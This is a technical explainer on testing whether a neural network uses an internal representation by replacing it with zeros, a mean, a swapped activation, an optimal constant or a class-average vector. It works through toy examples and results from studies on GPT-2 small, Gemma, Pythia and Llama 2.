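# Testing whether a neural network uses a representation by replacing it with a neutral or class-average vector

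## Carrying information and using it

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and produces new vectors from them, until the last layer produces an answer, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a text. Training determines what the numbers in the middle layers represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information a vector holds. They also have to work out whether that information affects the answer, because a vector can hold plenty of information that has no effect on it.

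One way to test whether a network uses the information it carries is to run it on an ordinary input, replace one internal vector with its average over many inputs, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output changes. That vector is a *representation*, meaning whatever the network holds at a given layer, component or position while it processes an input. A *component* is a part of the network whose output an experimenter can overwrite, from a single neuron to a whole block of layers.

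### Vectors inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Every token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, to which each layer makes two additions:

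hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The stream before layer *l* is hₗ₋₁. Attnₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads, h′ₗ is the stream after that output is added, and MLPₗ is the output of a multilayer perceptron. The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each pair of positions, then uses these weights to add a mix of information from other positions to the stream at each position. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and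 the network converts these scores into probabilities.

In an experiment, a researcher can replace one term of the sum and keep the others. Terms added later may still change, because later components take the altered stream as input.

### What a probe can show

Suppose a researcher has stored one layer's representations of many sentences and knows whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict that property from the representation. If it does well on new sentences, the representations contain the information, in the sense that a simple function can recover it. But a probe can also score well by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes *control tasks*, which check for this by measuring how well the same kind of probe does on random labels.

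When a probe can decode a property from a network's vector, people often say that the network "represents" the property. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, set out the standard objection that a correlation between vector and property does not make the vector a cause of anything. The researcher trained the probe, and the rest of the network played no part in that training. Later layers may apply quite different functions to the same vector, and the direction the probe relies on may have no effect on their outputs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could decode the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use that information.

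Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover information that is useless for the network's task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training set contained only pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from an encoder trained on this set with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for an encoder trained on an equal amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In a further comparison on the full training data, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%.

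Those were small recurrent networks, but the gap also appears in transformers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a language model gave the wrong answer. In those trials, a probe on the final-layer residual stream identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. The paper calls this "present but not used", which is a little too strong, because the right answer may have influenced the output but been outweighed. The probe result does show that recoverable information need not determine the output.

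Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what a model uses. They studied a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. It takes its answer from a summary position called the CLS token. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the prediction. This is expected, because once attention stops moving information from a shape's position to the CLS token, nothing stored at that position can affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the same replacement could change a prediction of 1 to 2. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't using a vector.

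A single probe can pick up both information the model uses and information it only carries. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's vectors down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's own True/False answer responded to small changes in them. Subtracting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were subtracted. Subtracting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random ones flipped 1%. The experiment did not test replacing features with an average.

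In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a property matters by removing it from the representation and observing how the model's behaviour changed. In the language model BERT, they found no correlation between how well probes recovered a property and how much it mattered to the task.

### The substitution test

According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the system must be able to get the feature wrong. A probe provides evidence only about the first condition, and testing the second requires intervening on the pattern.

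A *substitution test* is an intervention of this sort. Let A(x) be the value that a representation naturally takes on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when an experimenter sets that representation to a. The ordinary output is then M(x, A(x)). The test has four steps.

1. Choose a representation A, for example the output of one attention head at the last token.
2. Choose a replacement vector a.
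3. Run the network on x with a in place of A(x). The input and the weights stay the same, and everything downstream of the replacement runs as usual on whatever now reaches it.
4. Compare M(x, a) with M(x, A(x)), and repeat over many inputs.

Step 3 is what *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls a hard intervention. It replaces the mechanism that normally computes A with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms in place. The reasoning behind it is the interventionist view of causation, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward. On that view, X is a direct cause of Y if some manipulation of X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed.

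Studies differ most in step 2. A *neutral vector* is a replacement meant to carry no information about the particular input, such as the average of A over a *reference set* of inputs, though such an average may not be neutral. Replacing A with this average is called *mean ablation*. A *class prototype* is the average over inputs that share one label, such as all true statements. An *activation swap*, which Huang and Chang used, replaces A with A(x′), its value on one other input.

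### A linear example

A simple network computes the score s = 2z + u, where z is +1 for inputs of class A and −1 for inputs of class B, and u is some other input. A positive score means "class A". The classes are equally common, so the overall mean of z is 0. The input under test belongs to class A and has u = 0.5. The last column gives the result for a second network, which also carries z but computes its score as s = u.

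| Value of z | Score if s = 2z + u | Score if s = u |
|---|---|---|
| Natural value, +1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall mean, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B prototype, −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A probe on z would be perfect in both networks. Only the substitutions tell them apart.

In the first network, replacing z with the mean lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. The drop of 2 is how much more this input's z contributed than an average input's would, and the remaining 0.5 comes from u. The score is still positive, so an experimenter who counted only changed answers would record no effect. Replacing z with the class B prototype lowers the score by 4 and makes it negative. This removes the evidence for A and adds evidence for B, so the network answers B. In the second network, neither replacement changes the score, and the conclusion that z is unused is correct. In a real network, the same result could also mean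 that the network was using a copy of z elsewhere.

The choice of score also matters. For a class B input with u = 0.5, mean substitution raises the score by 2, from −1.5 to 0.5. The average change over both classes is zero, even though every input's score moved. An experimenter can avoid this cancellation by measuring each input's score in the direction of its correct answer.

### Mary, John and the logit difference

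Many substitution tests use a small language task called *indirect object identification*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model receives a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". The right answer is simply the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. This gave them as many test cases as they wanted, each with one right answer and one obvious wrong answer.

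Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference is positive when the model rates "Mary" as the more likely name. Over 100,000 examples the mean was 3.56, and the model rated the right name as more likely 99.3% of the time. Because a logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49% because other words also receive some probability, but the logit difference compares only the two names. If a substitution raises or lowers both names' logits equally, the difference stays the same. The measure also shows partial effects, like the drop from 2.5 to 0.5 above, that a count of wrong answers would miss. Tiwari and colleagues used the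 same kind of measure to compare True with False, and Huang and Chang used it to compare a count of 2 with a count of 1.

The sign of the change also shows whether a head was helping or hurting the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a form of activation swap, replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply for a few heads in the last layers, so those heads had been favouring the right name. It rose sharply for two other heads, which had been working against it. A researcher who looked only for drops in the logit difference would have missed those two.

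### From brain lesions to mean replacement

The substitution test is based on lesion studies in neuroscience. If damage to a brain region impairs a behaviour, researchers infer that the region helps produce it. Millière and Buckner recount that early work on artificial networks copied the method crudely, by switching off units at random. This work mainly showed that performance tends to decline gradually as the damage grows. Later studies switched off chosen units to find out what each was for, but had limited success because one unit often helps encode several things.

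Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied mediation analysis, a more precise tool from statistics that separates direct effects from those that pass through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", a version of GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this shift passes through one component, they kept the original sentence and set only that component to the value it takes on the edited one. In the notation above, this indirect effect compares M(x, A(x′)) with M(x, A(x)). To measure the direct effect,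 they edited the sentence and held the component at its original value.

They replaced the attention weights of whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small on a related set of sentences, in which the edit changed "she" to "he". Replacing ten heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), a study of image classifiers from the same year, used averages as replacements. It replaced the output of individual filters, the units of a convolutional network, with each filter's mean output over a set of validation images. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it stops the flow of information through the filter but preserves the average signal that later layers receive, which a vector of zeros would not. They scored each filter in the network Inception-v3 by its average contribution across many combinations of the other filters. Replacing the 10 highest-scoring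 of its 17,216 filters cut accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 74% to 38%, and replacing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Replacing 20 filters picked at random made no difference, so the drop depended on which filters were replaced.

Ghorbani and Zou nevertheless called this "zeroing out" the filters. Such loose naming is common. Geiger and colleagues note that "ablation" can refer to replacing activations with zeros, means or values from another input, or to adding noise. They also note that some authors use "activation patching", which properly means swapping activations, for ablations too. Two studies with the same word in their titles may therefore have put quite different vectors into the network.

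## Which vectors count as neutral

A neutral vector should remove a representation's information about the particular input without adding false information. A vector of zeros, for example, may fail to do this, because later layers can respond to zeros as they would to strong evidence. Researchers therefore use several replacements, and two of them sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

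### The candidates

The simplest replacement is zero, which deletes the component's entire term from the residual stream, including its average signal. Ghorbani and Zou preferred means for this reason. Suppose a head outputs A = 5 + z, where z is +1 or −1 depending on the input, and the network computes the score s = 2(A − 5) + u, which equals 2z + u, as in the earlier example. Replacing A with its mean, 5, raises or lowers the score by 2. Replacing A with 0 lowers the score by 12 or 8, and 10 of that drop comes from removing the mean, regardless of the input.

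*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set and the input's deviation from that mean. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros for the same reason as Ghorbani and Zou, and because zeroing gave them noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros at first but repeated its main experiments with means, since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* still relied on zeroing because the mean replacements it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It took a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

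An activation swap replaces the representation with its value on another input instead of an average. That input can be random (a *random swap*, or resample ablation) or an altered copy of the original prompt (a *matched swap*, or counterfactual ablation). The replacement can also be a neuron's most common value or a constant optimised to harm the network's performance as little as possible.

| Replacement | Vector put in place of A(x) | Does it depend on the input x? |
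|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | Average of A over a reference set | No |
| Mean at each position | Average of A at the same token position | Only through the position |
| Mean over altered prompts | Average of A over prompts without the information that gives the answer | No, unless each template has its own mean |
| Random swap | A(x′), with x′ drawn at random | No |
| Matched swap | A(x′), with x′ an altered copy of x | Yes |
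| Most common value | Each neuron's most frequent value | No |
| Optimal constant | The constant with the lowest average loss | No |

### The reference set decides what goes

Averaging over the reference set removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. For example, the mean output of a name-copying head over sentences with many different names no longer favours "Mary", but it can still favour names over other words.

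Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats one name, so a mean over those sentences would still contain the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs to find the answer. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and they wanted to preserve such grammatical information. However, if a head signals that all the names are different, the three-name mean will contain that signal, which is false of the sentence under test.

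Averaging separately at each position can fail when prompts differ in length. In Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), only the longest prompt reached the last positions, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own value. They instead took a single mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

The choice of replacement vector can change which parts of a network count as necessary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input leaves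 them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing removes the position information, which makes the connection essential. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search algorithms that used swapping, but treated the connections found necessary by zeroing as the correct answer, and all three algorithms fell short. When the correct answer was instead defined by swapping, all three scored perfectly when working on connections. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the task of predicting indirect objects, they recommend zeros to a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and means to one who takes that behavior as given.

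A matched swap has a similar limitation, because it can only remove information that differs between the two prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an example from a model of Python code. The model has to continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The two prompts in each test pair used the same variable name, but the name varied across pairs. Swapping within pairs therefore missed the part of the model that copies the name to the end of the prompt, while mean ablation detected it.

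### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have performed without a given component. They measure the damage from a replacement as a *loss gap*, the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original model's. In their experiments, they measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

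As in any substitution test, only the component's value may change. Tests that use a neutral vector also require the new value to be statistically independent of the input. Zeros, means over the whole reference set and random swaps all qualify. Matched swaps do not, because they take the new vector from an altered prompt that usually shares most of its words with the original, so the vector may carry useful information about the input. Strictly, Wang and colleagues' template means do not qualify either, since they depend on which template the input came from.

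Even an independent replacement can do damage in two ways. It can remove information about the input that the model would have used (*deletion*), and it can insert information that isn't true of the input (*spoofing*). The inserted vector may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the rest of the network's activity and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

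Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input removes the same information, but the classifier then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

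Miller and colleagues found nearly the same thing in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on a task of recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with means, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead swapped in values from prompts about other athletes, accuracy fell to 0%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the swap pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

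A researcher measuring how much the model relied on the component wants the effect of deletion alone, so any effect of spoofing is measurement error.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson's remedy is to choose the constant that does the least damage. In the notation of the substitution test, let g(a) be the average loss when the vector a replaces the component's value on every input:

g(a) = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X, A(X)) ) ]

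Here X is a random input, L is the loss and E is the average over inputs. The *optimal constant* a* is the vector that minimizes g.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller gap than a*. Let V be any such replacement, fixed or random. Because V is independent of the input, the inputs keep their usual distribution when V takes a particular value a, so the average loss in those cases is g(a). The overall loss is therefore the average of g(V), which is at least g(a*) because every value of g(V) is. This argument does not apply to matched swaps, because they can suit the replacement to each input.

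The result gives a way to separate damage caused by missing information from damage caused by spoofing. Suppose a random swap has a gap of 0.05 and the optimal constant, a*, has a gap of 0.01. Missing information cannot explain the extra 0.04, because the constant contains no information about the particular input either. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain in the 0.01, since every value the component could take may mean something to later layers. In practice there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

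They tested this on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, replacing each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. The middle column below shows, for the median component, the optimal constant's gap as a share of the gap from each of the other methods. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from matched swaps, where 1 means the order is identical.

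| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with matched swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random swap | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched swap | 88.9% | 1 |

If Li and Janson are right about the excess, spoofing accounted for two-thirds of the gap from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the gap from zeroing for the median component. The small gaps are not themselves evidence that the method works, because the proof guarantees that the optimal constant gives a smaller gap than other constants and random swaps. The rank correlation is better evidence, but only to the extent that matched swaps are a good standard. Li and Janson think matched swaps are probably the best of the earlier measures when a researcher can construct them well, because an altered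 prompt that shares most of its words with the original is less likely to conflict with the rest of the network.

Averaged over all 156 components, the gap was 0.0296 for matched swaps and 0.0035 for optimal constants. The two methods were close for the median component, so a minority of components with large gaps must account for most of that difference.

### A feature that matters only through its square

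Replacing a representation with its mean can produce a false positive. Let z again be +1 or −1 with equal probability, but suppose the network computes s = z² + u. Since z² is always 1, the score is always 1 + u. The only information z carries about the input is its sign, which has no effect on the score.

Suppose z is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network adds z² to its score. Replacing z with its mean, 0, lowers the score by 1 on every input, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses z to tell inputs apart. Replacing z with either +1 or −1 changes nothing, because z² is still 1. The mean fails here because z is never 0, and later layers respond differently to 0 than to +1 or −1.

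The table compares this network with the linear one from before. It gives the average squared change in the score.

| Replacement for z | If s = 2z + u | If s = z² + u |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Random swap | 8 | 0 |
| Constant +1 | 8 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 4 (at 0) | 0 (at +1 or −1) |

In the linear network, the mean is the optimal constant. A random swap doubles the squared change compared with using the mean, because half the time it inserts the opposite value. Li and Janson show that no constant does better than the mean whenever the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance. Most of a transformer is far from linear, and there the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

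Replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value would also have given the right answer in the squared example, because the neuron really takes that value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed this replacement in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* and called it *peak ablation*. They sort each neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. They hypothesize that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is in the input, and that moving it away from that default adds noise. Most of the attention neurons they plotted had a single peak near zero, so zero, the mean and the peak were nearly the same for those neurons. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, one on each side of zero.

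In the language model Mistral 7B, replacing a random half of the attention neurons reduced accuracy at predicting the next token from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Values from random text or random characters reduced it to between 18% and 27%. In a vision transformer, the results for peaks, means and zeros were statistically indistinguishable. With 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peaks did worse than zeros (6.4% against 11.2%). Peaks are thus a modest improvement in some models. They are also chosen separately for each neuron, so a vector made of them may be a combination that the network never produces.

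How much spoofing matters depends on whether a test looks for preserved performance or for damage. Chan and colleagues objected in 2022 that mean ablation pushes a model into unfamiliar states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation against this objection. The paper's tests keep a small set of components and replace the rest with their means. Unfamiliar values should hurt performance far more often than they help, so if the small set still does the task, the result is credible. But when a researcher replaces one component and looks for damage, harm from unfamiliar values counts as evidence that the component matters, as in the squared feature example.

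### How far the replacements disagree

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives a case where the choice of neutral vector made no difference. A language model learned to continue a pattern of sums whose answers were all one too high. The study replaced the outputs of a group of attention heads with zeros, with their means over 100 ordinary sums, and with their values from a matched ordinary sum. All three replacements cut accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%.

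Results do not generally agree like this. Miller and colleagues studied tests of *circuits*, sets of components that researchers believe carry out a task. Such a test keeps the circuit, replaces everything else and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% for their circuit of 26 heads, using means at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores when they swapped in activations from three-name sentences instead of means. When they replaced individual connections between components, rather than whole outputs, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

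The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute each mean, probably because a mean over a few prompts still leans towards the names in them and so spoofs a little. Scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average, with some reaching tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers who had started with another method might have settled on a different circuit, and so explained differently how the model does the task.

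*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replaced each head in GPT-2 small on its own and ranked the heads by the effect. It then tested how well this ranking identified the known backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with random swaps, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The choice of replacement can also change the rankings of methods for finding important components. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, circuits found with matched swaps beat those found with means or optimal constants, which scored about the same. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeated the benchmark's evaluation with zeros, and several methods that had done well with swaps did much worse.

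The sharpest disagreement between zeroing and mean ablation comes from a 2026 experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. An independent researcher wanted to know which attention head drove a feature in layer 12 that became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing the head that mattered most to the model's overall performance on the task. But replacing the same head's output with its mean raised the feature's activity by 7%, and no head in the layer noticeably reduced it when mean-ablated. The apparent circuit, with one head driving one feature, showed up only under zeroing.

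The researcher took the mean over the test sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If the head signals repetition, the mean may have preserved that signal. Wang and colleagues had used sentences without a repeated name to avoid this problem. The results therefore don't establish the natural reading, which is that zeroing removed a constant contribution that later computation relied on, and that the head's variation from input to input didn't matter. A mean over sequences with no repetition would help settle whether the head drives the feature.

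A fixed replacement vector is further from the representation's natural value on some inputs than on others, so the size of the disturbance varies between prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses this problem. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the result depends on the replacement value, the measure and the reference set, but that studies often leave these implicit.

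### Could a fitted constant hide real dependence?

Fitting a constant means searching for the value that makes a component look least important. One objection is that this search may understate the component's importance. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each position, so an optimiser has plenty of freedom to find values that compensate for the head's absence, perhaps by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

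Li and Janson searched automatically for circuits that would beat the hand-found circuit for indirect objects without being larger. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with means or with values swapped in from other inputs, the search reduced the loss gap by 84–85%. When they used optimal constants instead, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the hand-found one. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since careful manual work had presumably found the components that matter. But the fitted constants might also have compensated for whatever the manual circuit lacked.

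A constant vector is the same for every input, so it cannot supply information that varies between inputs. It can push the model towards names in general, but not towards "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in the next. If the model gives exactly the same outputs on a set of inputs after the replacement, it does not need input-specific information from the component to produce them.

This reply is weaker when the gap is small but not zero, because the gap is averaged over inputs. If z is +1 on 99 of 100 inputs to the same linear network, replacing z with +1 changes nothing on those 99. The average change is therefore small, even though the network depends completely on z for the remaining input.

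Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found something similar in GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. They kept the circuit found by hand, replaced the other heads, and checked whether the circuit made the same mistakes as the full model. The first column gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers, measured from a baseline with everything replaced.

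| Replacement outside the circuit | Share of preference recovered | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Swap from a three-name prompt | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | 10.0% |

With optimal constants, the circuit looked nearly complete by the usual score but reproduced only a tenth of the model's errors. In a further experiment with means, Zhang and colleagues restored omitted heads at 63 positions. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the model's correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The omitted heads clearly mattered on the sentences the model got wrong, but the average score barely reflected this.

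The case against fitted constants specifically is less clear, since ordinary means did almost as badly. Swaps scored higher partly because of noise. With only two names to choose from, a disturbance that flips answers at random will match some of the model's errors, and the swaps also changed about 9% of its correct answers. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the hand-found circuit reproduced more of the model's errors with optimal constants (42.5%) than with swaps (38.9%) or means (35.8%). Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, which would expose this kind of hidden dependence with any replacement.

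Another option is to train the network to have a neutral value from the start. Dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, teaches later layers to handle zero as the value of a missing component. Li and Janson accept that zeroing would then accurately measure the effect of deleting a component, but the network would no longer be the one the researcher set out to study. Dropout also favors networks that spread the same computation over many components, so that losing any one does little harm. This makes it harder to find where a given computation happens.

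## What replacing a vector with a class average tests

A neutral vector can show that a network needs what a representation holds, but not which part of it matters. If overwriting a vector with an overall mean makes a network worse at judging true and false statements, it may have lost the truth value, the topic or anything else that varied across the reference set. A class prototype allows a more specific test. For a label c, it is the average

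μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ A(xᵢ), summing over the n_c inputs with label c

The prototype is an average, so it keeps what its inputs have in common. If later layers read a statement's truth from a vector, overwriting that vector with the prototype of false statements should make the network answer "false".

### Four operations

Suppose an input x belongs to class a, and the researcher wants the network to treat it as a member of class b. The input's representation is A(x) = μ_a + d, where μ_a is the average representation of class a and d is the input's deviation from that average. Studies use four operations, which differ in what they do with d.

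| Operation | New vector | In terms of d | What survives of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the whole vector | μ_b | μ_b | Nothing |
| Overwrite along chosen directions | A(x) + P(μ_b − A(x)) | μ_b + d − Pd | Everything outside those directions |
| Add the difference between prototypes | A(x) + (μ_b − μ_a) | μ_b + d | All of d |
| Activation swap | A(x′), with x′ from class b | μ_b + d′ | Nothing, and the details of x′ come in |

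The matrix P keeps the part of a vector lying along the chosen directions and discards the rest. The third column assumes that these directions include the line from μ_a to μ_b.

Overwriting the whole vector is the most destructive operation because it also removes information unrelated to the class. If the network needs the subject of the sentence from the same vector, the output gets worse even when the class changes as intended. Adding the difference between the class averages keeps this other information, so it cannot show that class information alone is enough. It also keeps the excess when an input's class signal is unusually strong. If z averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, adding the difference to a class A input with z = 2 gives 0, whereas overwriting z gives −1. An activation swap brings in details of the other input, such as its specific names. Swaps are still the standard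 tool in research on how language models link names to attributes, according to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025).

The three operations that use averages work only if the classes have different averages. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class A and always 0 in class B. The average of z is then 0 in both classes, so replacing one prototype with the other changes nothing, even if the network tells the classes apart by computing z². An activation swap would reveal the dependence.

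### Three replacements for the same vector

A fuller test runs each input of class a three times, each time with a different vector in the same place:

- its own class prototype, μ_a, to see whether class information is enough
- the overall mean, to see whether the network needs the information
- the other class's prototype, μ_b, to see whether the output moves to class b.

In the earlier linear example, where s = 2z + u, a class A input scores 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5 under these replacements. The table lists some patterns of answers that a real network could give.

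| Own prototype | Overall mean | Other prototype | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | b | The network takes the class from this vector and needs little else in it for this answer |
| Right | Right | b | The vector can change the answer, but other evidence is enough without it |
| Right | Right | Right | The answer does not depend on the class average here; the information may be unused, or the network may hold a copy elsewhere |
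| Wrong | Wrong | b | The intervention may push every input towards b, so the test needs repeating on inputs from class b |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, but not b | The network needs something else in the vector, or does not recognise the averages |

If the researcher counts only answers, the linear network shows the second pattern, even though the mean removed most of the evidence.

Replacing a vector with the average for its own class can raise accuracy above normal. Unlike with a neutral vector, the researcher picks the class average by looking up the input's label, so the replacement can supply the right class where the network would have computed the wrong one. One safeguard is to report results separately for the inputs that the network already got right.

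Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used task averages to restore performance on prompts with uninformative examples or none. They gave models prompts with example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word to complete. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and overwrote one head at a time with its task average. They measured each head's effect as the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they summed the task averages of the ten most effective heads and added the sum to the residual stream. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples. Task averages can therefore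 supply much of what the examples normally would. These results do not show that the model needs those heads when the examples are intact. Replacing the heads' outputs with their overall mean would test that.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, replaced whole vectors with the average for another class, where each class was a concept. They prompted Meta's Llama 2 7B to translate a French word, such as the word for "lemon", into Chinese. At the last token of that word, they replaced the residual stream from a given layer onward with its average over prompts that translated "book" from several languages. When the replacement began in layers 0 to 15, the model produced the Chinese word for "book". When it began later, the model still translated "lemon". Averaging over languages improved the translations, whereas it should have produced an unusable mixture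 if the model held each concept only in a form tied to one language.

### Predicted answers and lost accuracy

If the replacement changes the network's answer to one the researcher predicted, that is usually stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. Many disturbances cause errors, including the spoofing described earlier, but few produce one particular error. With ten equally likely classes, a random error would land on the predicted class only one time in nine. With two classes, every error is the predicted answer, so the researcher has to compare accuracy with chance. Accuracy should be about 50% if the network has merely lost the information, and close to zero if the intervention has redirected it to the other class.

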